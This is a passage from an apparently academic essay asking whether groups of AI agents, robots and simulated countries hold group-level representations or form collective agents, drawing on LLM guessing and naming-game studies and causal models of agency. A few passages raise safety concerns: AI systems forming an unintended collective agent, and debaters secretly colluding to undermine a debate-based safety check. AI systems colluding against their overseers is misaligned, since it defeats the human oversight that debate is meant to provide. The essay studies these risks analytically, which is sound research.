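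Riedl concludes that prompts can turn an aggregate of agents into a collective. The results on predictability support this better than the results on synergy, which also depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and used a strict baseline, only groups with the instruction showed synergy between pairs (p = 0.025). With the same three levels but a different correction, they were the only groups that showed none (p = 0.99).

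The link to success is also weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl also estimated how much the instruction helped groups by increasing their synergy, and found an indirect effect of 0.034 (p = 0.053), just short of the usual threshold for significance. The link to success is hard to estimate because groups stop playing when they succeed, so unsuccessful groups have longer to develop patterns. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished by then.

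Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded in 51% to 75% of games, depending on the model and prompt. Groups running on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in only 5.5% to 14%, mostly because they kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same reasoning. An agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and look for a whole number in between, although it was more likely that the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

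All four models showed synergy between pairs of agents when Riedl pooled the groups. The guesses of three Qwen3 agents did not predict the group's next error. In the three stronger models, adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair improved the prediction, unlike in the main GPT-4.1 results. Different statistical tests may partly explain this contrast.

### Six hundred weak results

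On the whole-minus-parts measure, about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined all 600 p-values using Fisher's method, the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both results can be true. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, which means that many weak results in the same direction can be significant when pooled, even if none is significant alone. If every one of the 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, the pooled p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

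A little synergy in most groups would produce this pattern, but so would a slight mismatch between the shuffled data and real games without coordination, because Fisher's method would count the same small bias 600 times. In a separate check, Riedl removed time trends and found that the typical score was above the shuffled baseline in every condition, though at least a quarter of the groups were below it. The evidence therefore supports a claim about these groups on average. It is little help in deciding whether a particular group was synergistic and worked as a unit. The measure for pairs is more useful for this, since about a third of groups were significant individually.

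Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should use measures like these whenever they claim that a system is more than the sum of its parts. "Synergy" can mean that a team outperforms its members, that parts of a network interact, or that a person works better with an AI system, which makes such claims hard to compare or even dispute. Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This is an improvement on vaguer claims because it can be tested and found false, as the claim about triples was for most of the GPT-4.1 groups.

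They also acknowledge several limits. The researcher has to choose what counts as a part, what the target is and how far ahead to look. A full decomposition is impractical with six or more parts, so a study of ten agents has to work with pairs and triples. Small samples bias the estimates upwards. There is also no agreed way to separate redundancy from synergy, because the decomposition has four unknowns and the data give only three equations.

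Their example of an AND gate shows how much this matters. The target is 1 only if two random bits are both 1. The two bits together carry 0.81 bits of information about the target, and each carries 0.31 alone. One common rule treats the smaller of the individual amounts as redundant. Since both are 0.31, neither bit has unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy. Another method measures synergy as the amount one could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either input, which is 0.31 bits here.

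### From synergy to representation

The guessing game is much like the AND gate. Suppose two players each guess high or low at random, and the total is too high only if both guess high. Their guesses together carry synergistic information about the feedback. Both players then react to the feedback, so their present guesses also jointly predict their next ones. Neither player has thought about the other, and the synergy comes entirely from the rule that adds their guesses.

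One of Riedl's checks subtracts what ten identical searchers would have done. But identical searchers all make the same guess, so they lack the random differences that produce synergy between these two players. Simulated players that differ at random and follow the feedback without considering anyone else might be a harder baseline to beat. Riedl acknowledges that simple systems can have synergy, and warns against treating it as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

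Synergy is relevant to the tests of information and level because parts of the group jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. But two coins tossed in different cities carry one bit of synergy about whether they match, and nobody would say that the coins represent this. A group-level representation also doesn't need synergy. On the ship, the fix was in one place, on the chart, and it was a much better candidate for a group-level representation than anything a statistical analysis of the crew's separate readings would probably have found.

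The test of use is the main obstacle. An agent in the guessing game receives only its own past guesses and the shared feedback. If an experimenter raised one agent's guess by 2 and lowered another's by 2, the pattern between those two agents would change, but the total would not. The other eight agents would receive the same feedback as before and have no reason to act differently. A joint pattern might therefore help an observer predict the group even if the group could not respond to it. Randomising the prompts can show that an instruction changed the pattern, but not that the pattern guided the group. Riedl and Rosas likewise advise researchers not to infer a mechanism from synergy without further evidence, such as the effects of disabling some of the parts.

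The total of the ten guesses is a better candidate for a group representation. It is wrong whenever it misses the target, no agent knows it, and it affects the next round because the game's software compares it with the target and reports the result. The software plays the same role as the boiler's controller, so we can again ask whether it belongs to the group. If it does, the group has something like an estimate that it keeps correcting. Otherwise, each agent just reads a message from outside and acts on it. The emergence measures don't help decide the question, because ten identical searchers with no synergy between them would have the same kind of total.

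### People playing the same game

Human groups get better at this game with practice, partly because some players adjust less than others. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared recorded games played by groups of 2 to 17 people with games played by language models. In games where the feedback included the size of the error, human groups corrected on average about 77% of the error in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139%, which tends to send the total past the target.

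In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number throughout such a game, which left fewer people to coordinate. No model agent did this. Advising the agents to develop consistent roles did not reliably help, and neither did mixing models in one group. But model groups were not always worse. When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", as in Riedl's experiment, medium-sized groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step needed 7.6 rounds on average, compared with 10.8 for people.

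Maini and colleagues also trained a smaller model to keep its guess more often. Groups often did best when agents sometimes kept their guesses and sometimes changed them. But an agent that keeps its guess has a role in the group without necessarily sharing in a representation. The study did not repeat Riedl's measurements of synergy. It also used models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so newer agents may well coordinate better.

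### Biases that appear only in populations

A population of agents can also develop a preference that its members lack. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds, but the prompts didn't mention a population. Even so, the whole population usually settled on one letter.

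When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no record of earlier rounds showed no significant preference in any of the four models tested. Yet populations of each model ended up favouring one letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this began in Llama 3.1 70B, whose agents chose M 51% of the time in their first round, 49% in their second and 56% in their third. Agents that had played M while their partner played Q, and then Q while their partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, unbiased agents would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but these agents chose it only 45% of the time.

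The bias was therefore in how individual agents responded to certain memories, so testing them with no memories could not reveal it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how a single agent responds to every possible memory and used those responses to simulate whole populations. The simulations closely matched populations of real models. Interaction could even reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

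This resembles the court's verdict, which depended on more than the judges' opinions about liability. The convention can usually be predicted from each agent's responses to all possible memories and the rules for pairing agents, but not from the agents' first choices alone. The population's bias is therefore a real and surprising effect of interaction, but it does not show that the population has a state that explains more than its members' states do.

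Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerge spontaneously. When they described the game to a range of models, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. The agents might just be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked identified the game as one played with a single partner. If agents had rigidly stuck to their first successful choice, different pairs would have ended up using different letters, which would have hindered agreement across the population. The reply makes a good case that interaction matters. It also suggests that no agent was considering the population as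 a whole, but this doesn't show that the population itself represented anything.

Later experiments give further reasons for caution. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents running on five of the models chose the same name in each of their first twenty interactions, always the first in a list of ten, so they had nothing to negotiate. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in mixed populations the stronger model's choice of name takes over, because stronger models more firmly repeat whatever is most common in their own memories. This explanation again depends on how individual agents respond.

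A convention also does not clearly pass the test of possible error, because no letter is the right one. An agent can wrongly expect its next partner to say M, but that is the individual agent's mistake. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) asks whether such a consensus reflects collective reasoning, a systematic bias or random sampling. If the consensus results largely from chance, it carries information about the population's history but not about anything the agents were trying to find out.

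In these naming games, the agents never learn what the population as a whole is doing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested populations in which they do. At each step, one agent receives everyone else's current opinion on a question with two possible answers, then states its own. It has no memory of earlier steps. The chance that it picks the first answer is approximately

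P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agent's own bias. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided population, an agent picks the first opinion about 60% of the time. But if more than 96% of the population holds the second opinion, the agent picks the first less than 4% of the time. The population can therefore stay with an opinion that its members would not otherwise favour.

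De Marzo and colleagues, who study this as a safety risk, added 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50 and later removed them. On a question about gender, the population changed its opinion and kept the new one after the stubborn agents left. On a question about energy, it returned to its old opinion, even when the researchers had added 225 stubborn agents. They call the lasting change a collective memory because the population's state depends on an influence that no agent remembers.

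The majority opinion is a stronger candidate than the synergy in the guessing game, because it carries information about past influence and every agent receives it and acts on it. It also plausibly passes the test of level, since no agent stores the history it depends on. But if the majority opinion represents past influence, it is hard to say how it could be wrong, as with the direction in which a group of ants is pulling. If it represents the right answer to the question, it can be wrong, but stubborn agents can change it without supplying any evidence about the answer.

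## Artificial agents that learn a shared model of their surroundings

An agent that has to predict what it will observe next constantly gets evidence about whether its predictions are right, unlike an agent that only hears other agents' opinions. A world model is a learned predictor that keeps a compressed summary of what the agent has observed and done, and uses it to predict the next observation. For example, a robot with a good world model could predict that pushing a cup off a table will make it fall.

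A world model normally belongs to one agent. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025) connected two agents' world models through messages and called the result a collective world model. The name suggests that the pair itself has a model, in addition to the one each agent has.

### Two agents drawing a star

The two simulated agents jointly move a point to trace a star-shaped curve. Agent A sees the point's horizontal position, x, and agent B sees its vertical position, y. The researchers varied how precisely each agent could see the other coordinate by sorting that coordinate's values into bins. With eight bins, A sees roughly how high the point is, while a single bin gives it no information about height. Neither agent sees the other's observations or internal state.

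Each agent pushes the point along one diagonal, so every push changes both coordinates. This lets an agent learn something about the other coordinate without messages. If x changes by more than A's own push explains, the rest must come from B's push. A could then work out how y has changed, but it still wouldn't know where y started.

Each message is a pair of numbers that an agent infers from the state of its own world model, and nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. During training, each agent learns to reconstruct its own observations, to predict how its internal state will change, and to match its messages to its partner's. The matching uses a measure called InfoNCE, which rewards an agent when its message is close to its partner's message from the same moment and far from its partner's messages from other moments. If only closeness were rewarded, the agents could agree perfectly by always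 sending the same two numbers. The agents learn how to push by imitating expert demonstrations.

When they draw, the agents exchange their messages from the last ten steps. Each agent checks whether its own messages or its partner's better explain what it recently observed, and uses the better set to choose its next push.

Nomura and colleagues compared this communicating pair with a connected pair, in which a single message came from both agents' internal states, and with a separate pair that did not communicate. They scored each drawing by how closely it matched the star. When every agent could see both coordinates, all three pairs did about as well as a single agent that saw everything. When the agents' views were limited, the connected pair did best, followed by the communicating pair and then the separate pair. The communicating pair's lead over the separate pair grew as the number of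 bins fell.

The researchers also switched off the messages in the trained communicating pair, leaving each agent with only the messages it inferred itself. This made little difference with two or more bins, but with one bin the pair consistently drew better when it could communicate. This is good evidence that the agents used the messages, at least where neither agent could see the other coordinate.

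There is also good evidence that the messages carried information. The communicating pair's messages followed the point's movements more closely than the connected pair's did, although the connected pair drew better. Nomura and colleagues suggest that the agents made poor use of what they had learned because they only imitated an expert and never experienced their own failures.

Later agents learned from rewards instead. *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) tested such agents in a game called CatchApple, where they sometimes lose sight of information they need and could not recover it by pooling their current observations. Agents whose messages drew on their world models' record of the past scored four to five times as much as agents whose messages described only the present.

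Agents can communicate usefully without having a group-level representation. In another of Takayama and colleagues' games, one agent can see which of 16 cells contains a reward but can't move, while the other can move and dig but can't see the reward. A message from the first agent might just pass on what that agent already represents, like a sailor reporting a bearing by telephone.

The drawing pair is a less obvious case. Nomura and colleagues' mathematics starts with one shared message inferred from both agents' states, then approximates it by multiplying the two agents' separate probability estimates, because neither agent can see the other's state. If A were sure about x but not y, and B were sure about y but not x, the product would be precise about both. But the agents never calculate this product while they draw, and in that respect it is like the average temperature in the building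 with ten separate heaters.

The agents use two sets of messages, which turn out nearly identical. They resemble two jurors who have talked and now agree, so the pair does poorly on the test of level. The connected pair is a better candidate for having a single representation, because its one message depends on both agents' states and affects both. However, its designers achieved this by more or less joining the two agents into one.

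### Agreeing on a name

The drawing agents apply a much broader idea. According to predictive coding theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal model when the predictions fail. In *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, Taniguchi (2024) extends this theory to societies, proposing that language does for a society what an internal model does for a brain. In his account, each person observes only part of the world, and a shared language arises as people jointly infer a description that helps to predict what all of them observe.

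Since people can't inspect one another's brains, they would have to do this by talking. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) shows how two artificial agents can do it. In the naming game, both agents look at the same object from different angles, and each forms an internal state, z, that summarises its view. Each also has a current sign, w, for the object, though the signs mean nothing at first.

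In one exchange, the speaker proposes a sign, usually one that fits its own state well. The listener accepts the proposal with probability

r = min(1, P(z_Li | φ_Li, w_Sp) / P(z_Li | φ_Li, w_Li))

Here w_Sp is the speaker's sign, w_Li is the listener's current sign, z_Li is the listener's state, and φ_Li is what the listener has learned about how signs relate to states. The listener always accepts a sign that fits its state at least as well as its current one. If the new sign fits only half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. Nobody tells the agents whether a sign was right. After the agents have gone through all the objects, the listener updates what it has learned and they swap roles.

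Suppose there are only two signs, "ba" and "do", which are equally common. The speaker's state favours "ba", so the speaker proposes it 80% of the time. The listener's state fits "do" twice as well as "ba", so the listener always accepts a switch from "ba" to "do" but accepts a switch from "do" to "ba" only half the time. If the two states stay fixed and the exchange is repeated many times, the listener's sign will be "ba" two-thirds of the time.

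Someone who could see both states would reach the same figure. The speaker's evidence favours "ba" by four to one and the listener's favours "do" by two to one, so together they favour "ba" by two to one. The listener doesn't need to see the speaker's evidence, because that evidence has already affected how often the speaker proposes each sign. Taniguchi and colleagues prove more generally that the game is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) extends the method to three or more agents.

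Taniguchi and colleagues tested the game on handwritten digits and on photographs of fruit and vegetables, with one agent seeing each picture rotated. The sorting scores below are 1 if an agent's signs match the true categories perfectly and about 0 if they match only by chance. The agreement scores measure how well the two agents' signs match each other, on a similar scale.

| | Digits: sorting by each agent | Digits: agreement | Fruit: sorting by each agent | Fruit: agreement |
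|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rule | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Accept every sign | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One program sees both states | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

The agents sorted the pictures about as well as a program with access to both agents' states. On the fruit, agents that accepted every sign did worse than agents that never communicated, so the listener's judgment about which signs to accept matters as much as the exchange of signs.

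It is less clear that people follow this rule. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, asked ten pairs of people to name coloured patches, and recorded whether each listener accepted the speaker's name. The rule predicted the listeners' choices better than four alternatives. But listeners accepted a name with a probability of roughly 0.48 + 0.51r, where r is the probability that the rule would accept it, so they accepted almost half of the names that the rule would nearly always reject.

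With that habit, the listener in the example would use "ba" about 75% of the time instead of 67%. This is closer to the speaker's 80%, so the listener's evidence would count for less than it should. The experiment supports the idea that people weigh names against what they see, but not that their conversations combine evidence as accurately as the theorem requires. Taniguchi says there is not yet enough evidence for his hypothesis.

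Even if the hypothesis is true, the test of level is still difficult. In the naming game, both agents' observations shape the signs, but each agent stores its own signs. If one agent left, the other would keep using signs that partly reflected its former partner's observations, and its own memory would explain how it used them.

### Whose model is a language model?

*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) uses the hypothesis to explain how large language models contain so much information about a world they have never perceived. People encode their experience in language, and a model that learns to predict their text reconstructs the structure of what they collectively know. On this view, the language model statistically approximates a "collective world model" already present in the language.

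One example from Taniguchi and colleagues is older language models, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "UK" from those for "London" and adding those for "France" gives roughly the numbers for "Paris". They say that this pattern comes from people's shared picture of the world.

But a simpler possible explanation is that a language model learns the pattern from sentences many people wrote separately about capital cities. It could do this even if the writers had never jointly inferred anything. Collective inference might still explain how people came to share the word "capital", but a language model's knowledge is weak evidence for that account because both explanations predict it. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their claim is limited.

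Even if they are right about where the knowledge comes from, the representation doesn't necessarily belong to the people who wrote the text. The model's internal states guide the model's answers, not the writers' behaviour. Similarly, an economist's model may describe a country's households, but the households don't use it to decide what to buy. If people regularly consult a language model and act on its answers, they and the model form a larger system that does use those states, much as a crew uses a chart. That system exists because people consult the model, not because they wrote the text it learned from.

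Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on what the model represents. Suppose most people wrote that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model repeated this. The answer would accurately reflect what people believe but be wrong about the Wall. Someone who asks about the Wall presumably wants the truth about it, and by that standard the model has made a mistake.

### Robots with one memory

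Robot teams can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping a shared record. In *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) propose a blueprint for what they call embodied collective intelligence. Each robot controls its own body, but the team shares a memory of its surroundings, a ledger of who is doing what, and a library of skills. The memory might record that a particular robot saw a mug on the dining table ten minutes ago.

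The experiments tested only the shared memory, in simulated indoor spaces. Robots A and B had each explored about half of a space. Robot C had no record of the space, and robot D received A's and B's records merged into one. All four had the same body and software. Across 166 searches for objects, C succeeded 24.1% of the time, and A and B about 54% to 58%. D succeeded 77.1% of the time when the task described the object in words and 82.5% when it showed a picture.

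The merged record does well on the first three tests. It carries information about where things are, and it can be wrong, for instance if someone has moved the mug. Comparing C and D gives unusually direct evidence that the record is used, because only their memories differed.

For the test of level, it matters that the record contains more than A or B had learned alone, and that D had seen none of it. A sceptic can still say, as with Otto's notebook, that once D has read an entry, D's own state explains where it goes. D also worked alone, so the experiment did not show a team acting on a shared model. If several robots kept reading and correcting the same record, they would be much more like the ship's crew with its chart, and there would be a stronger case that the record belongs to the team.

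Whether a shared memory serves as the group's representation depends largely on who reads it. In Tan, Chi and colleagues' *RoboOS-NeXT* (2025), a central "brain" model reads a shared record of the scene, past events and each robot's condition, then divides a task among the robots. This model's role is like the plotter's, so a sceptic could say that its own state explains the plan. In *Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026), warehouse robots add what they see to a fleet memory. If clutter blocks an aisle, the memory flags it on a live map, and an operator can ask days later why the robots changed their routes. An operator who uses the answer to write a report is using the representation, and if the fleet steers around the clutter because of the flag, the fleet is using it too.

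The two designs respond differently to losing a member. D could use what A and B had recorded without further help from them, so a shared memory can outlast the robots that supplied it. If one of the drawing agents were removed, the other could not move the point along both diagonals, and the drawing would fail regardless of what the remaining agent knew. Switching off the messages is therefore a better test of that pair than removing an agent.

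False information would also spread differently in the two systems. One bad entry in a common memory could mislead every robot that reads it, which is why Yan and colleagues want robots to check entries locally before acting. A drawing agent can ignore messages that don't fit its own observations, but this protects it least where it can't observe for itself and depends on its partner. If A can't see y at all, a message that is right about x and wrong about y might easily pass the check. Neither team tested this by planting false information. With the robots, a researcher could change the mug's recorded location and see whether D goes to the wrong room.

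## Simulated countries: judging agency by behaviour alone

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent if treating its joint action as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Unlike changing the recorded location of a mug in a team of robots, this test doesn't require looking inside the group. The idea is instrumentalist, in the tradition of Dennett, but they give it a mathematical form and require the predictions to hold when somebody changes part of the system. Their main concern is safety, since several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent whose goals differ from those of any of its members.

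### Causal games and simpler models

Jørgensen and colleagues represent a group as a causal game, a diagram of how decisions, chance events and payoffs affect one another. The game also includes the strategy behind each decision, so a researcher can ask how a player would behave if the world worked differently. A player counts as an agent with a particular goal if its strategy is always a best response, meaning no other strategy would serve that goal better in the circumstances.

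By itself, this would make everything an agent, because any strategy is a best response for something indifferent to every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change to the rest of the system would change its strategy. The central boiler's controller fails this condition, because it would still fire the boiler whenever the average fell below 19 °C, even if an engineer rewired the boiler so that firing it cooled the building. On this point the definition is stricter than List and Pettit's three conditions, which the boiler seemed to meet.

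Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to get from individuals to groups. A causal abstraction is a simpler model that gives the same results as a detailed one when a researcher makes matching changes to both. For the building with the boiler, a model that includes only the average temperature would qualify. Warming one room by 5 °C in the detailed model matches raising the average by 0.5 °C in the simple one, and both models then give the same result for whether the boiler fires. The simple model fails for the building with ten separate heaters, which don't respond to the average. On this account, a group is a collective agent if it has an abstraction in which a single agent replaces several.

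### An actor and a critic

Many AI systems that learn from rewards have an actor-critic design. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose an action for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither has the goal of getting the reward itself.

Suppose such a system can press a left or a right button. The left button turns on a light 30% of the time and the right button 60% of the time. A reward follows 90% of the time if the light is on and 20% of the time if it is off. The chance of a reward is then

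Left: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Right: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

An accurate critic predicts these two numbers, so the actor presses the right-hand button. If a researcher reverses the rewards, so that darkness brings a reward 90% of the time and light only 20%, the predictions become 0.69 for the left-hand button and 0.48 for the right-hand one, and the actor switches to the left.

Under a standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams, neither the actor nor the critic seems to have any reason to influence the light. Yet the whole system behaves as if it wanted the light on when that brings reward and off when it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could redraw the system as a single agent, but did not show why this was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent diagram is a valid abstraction. In that diagram, the agent's goal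 is the reward and there is no critic.

The proof assumes that the critic always predicts correctly. If someone tampered with the critic and lowered its prediction for the right button from 0.62 to 0.30, the actor would press the left button and the system would get less reward. Nothing in the single-agent model corresponds to this change, because the model leaves out the critic. A realist about representation would be especially interested in the critic's prediction, because it carries information about the reward, guides the action and can be wrong. The abstraction used to show that the system is an agent therefore leaves out the system's best candidate for a representation.

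A group whose members share a goal may still not count as a single agent, because that also depends on how the members reason. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose A or B. Both receive 1 point if they both choose A, 2 points if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick B twice. Two separate players can get stuck on A, because either of them would lose a point by switching alone. They would avoid this if each chose assuming that the other would adapt, and they could then count as one agent.

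### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries, with between 99 and 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total. Each country chooses a level of pollution, q, by some voting rule. Citizen i of a country has the utility function

U_i = a_i q − b_i q² − d_i Q²

Here Q is the total pollution of all five countries. The parameter a_i can be read as the benefit the citizen gets from their own country's pollution, b_i as how quickly this benefit runs out, and d_i as the harm from Q. The researchers lowered the citizens' values of a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. They wanted to know whether a much simpler model, with the five countries as its only players, could predict the result.

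Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, citizens report their utility functions and the country picks the level of pollution that maximises the sum. A system of payments makes it best for everyone to report honestly. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives

Σ(a_i q − b_i q² − d_i Q²) = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where A, B and D are the sums of the citizens' values. The total has the same form as one citizen's utility function, so the country behaves exactly like one very large citizen. Its best choice is

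q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The other two rules were median voting, in which the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels, and random dictatorship, in which it adopts the preferred level of a citizen picked at random. To see the difference, suppose a country has three citizens whose values of a are 4, 6 and 14, b and d are 1 for everyone, and the rest of the world emits 1 unit. The citizens' preferred emission levels for their country are then 0.5, 1 and 3 units. A campaign lowers the third citizen's a to 10, which lowers that citizen's preferred level to 2.

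| | Pollution before the campaign | Pollution after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Random dictator | 0.5, 1 or 3 | 0.5, 1 or 2 |

Under VCG, the campaign has the same effect as lowering the large citizen's A from 24 to 20. Under median voting, the country acts like its middle citizen, whom the campaign didn't reach. Since citizens vote on a single quantity, they avoid the inconsistent majorities that the court faced. But when b and d vary, the world's pollution can affect which citizen is in the middle, so a single utility function may fit only approximately. Under random dictatorship, the country acts like a different citizen from one draw to the next, so no fixed utility function describes all its choices.

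In the full simulation, a neural network learned to translate changes in the 1,000 citizens' preferences into goals for the five countries. The researchers trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay as it was before any change. The errors below are averages, summed over the five countries. For scale, the countries would emit about 8.3 units in total if every citizen had the middle value of each parameter.

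| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the five-country model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Improvement over the baseline | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The algebra already guaranteed the result for VCG, and the small remaining error comes from the network's training. The result for the median is more informative because no formula guaranteed it, but the low error shows only that the citizens' preferences predict pollution, not that each country has goals of its own. The equation for q can produce any five levels of pollution if the network can set A/B freely for each country. The network also used the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set each country's goals, so a country's supposed goals could depend on what foreigners wanted. A stricter test would set each country's goals using only the preferences of its own citizens.

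The network failed on random dictatorship, but it didn't know which citizens would be dictators. Anyone who did know could have predicted each country's pollution from its dictator's utility function. So on each draw such a country does behave like an agent, but its goals are just the dictator's and don't last.

Jørgensen and colleagues intend the example as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. They call VCG voting unrealistic, and they assume that changes in preferences affect A/B but not D/B, which they know to be true only for VCG. The equilibrium calculation also makes every country respond to the others' true levels of pollution, whereas a real government would have to estimate what other governments were about to do and could be wrong. The simulated countries can therefore pass a behavioural test of agency without having any state that stands for the rest of the world.

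### When a group cannot be an agent

A safety researcher might prefer to know that a set of AI systems does not form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. If no member would change its strategy in response to changes in how the rest of the system works, the group is at most a trivial agent.

The simple model that describes the group must meet two further conditions. Every change one could make in it must correspond to a possible change in the detailed model, and it must distinguish between the different situations to which the members respond. The ten separate heaters show why the second condition matters. Suppose an observer records only the average temperature, and someone opens a window in one room. A heater comes on although the average is still 20 °C, so the heating seems to have changed its strategy, even though every thermostat is following the same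 rule as before.

The result might eventually help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The method depends on the debaters not secretly working together, and a proof that they can't form a collective agent would give some assurance that they aren't. But debaters that learn or reason about each other will often adapt their strategies, and the result doesn't apply when they do.

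It does seem to apply to a swarm of bees if each bee follows fixed rules for dancing and signalling while the swarm looks for a home. Natural selection could change those rules over many generations, but not during the search. The swarm would then not count as a non-trivial agent, even though the number of scouts at a site is a good candidate for a group-level representation. The simulated countries are the reverse case, since they behave like agents but have no obvious representations.

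### Does good control require a model?

If successful behaviour always required an inner model, behaviour alone would be evidence of one, and the countries would be less of a puzzle. Conant and Ashby made the best-known attempt to prove something like this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a regulator that responds to the changing states of some system, and assume that each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, which means making the outcomes as predictable as they can be.

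Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same state with the same action. Suppose that a regulator sometimes heated a room in cold weather and sometimes didn't, with different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever was already more common, so it wasn't among the most successful. If the outcomes didn't differ, a simpler regulator could do just as well without the variation.

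The regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this being a model of the system. They acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but consider these unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function could be constant, so a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a model of a system it ignored. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading its author had seen on a mathematics paper.

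In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that a real internal model has to make predictions that represent variables in the system, in a form the agent can use. This requirement is close to the tests of information and use. Groups meet Conant and Ashby's weaker standard too easily. In the building with ten separate heaters, each pattern of temperatures produces one pattern of heating. By that standard, the heating as a whole would be a model of the building, even though nothing in it uses a state of the whole.

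### Beliefs that an observer can always find

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace this idea of a model with one based on beliefs. They call a system a good regulator if, from some starting point, it stays within a set of acceptable conditions for ever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently when new information arrives, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, its goal remains satisfied.

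Suppose a room warms by 1 °C a minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 18 °C. At the start of any minute, the temperature is 18, 19 or 20 °C if the heater is on for that minute, and 19, 20 or 21 °C if it is off. The observer treats these two lists as the thermostat's beliefs in its two states.

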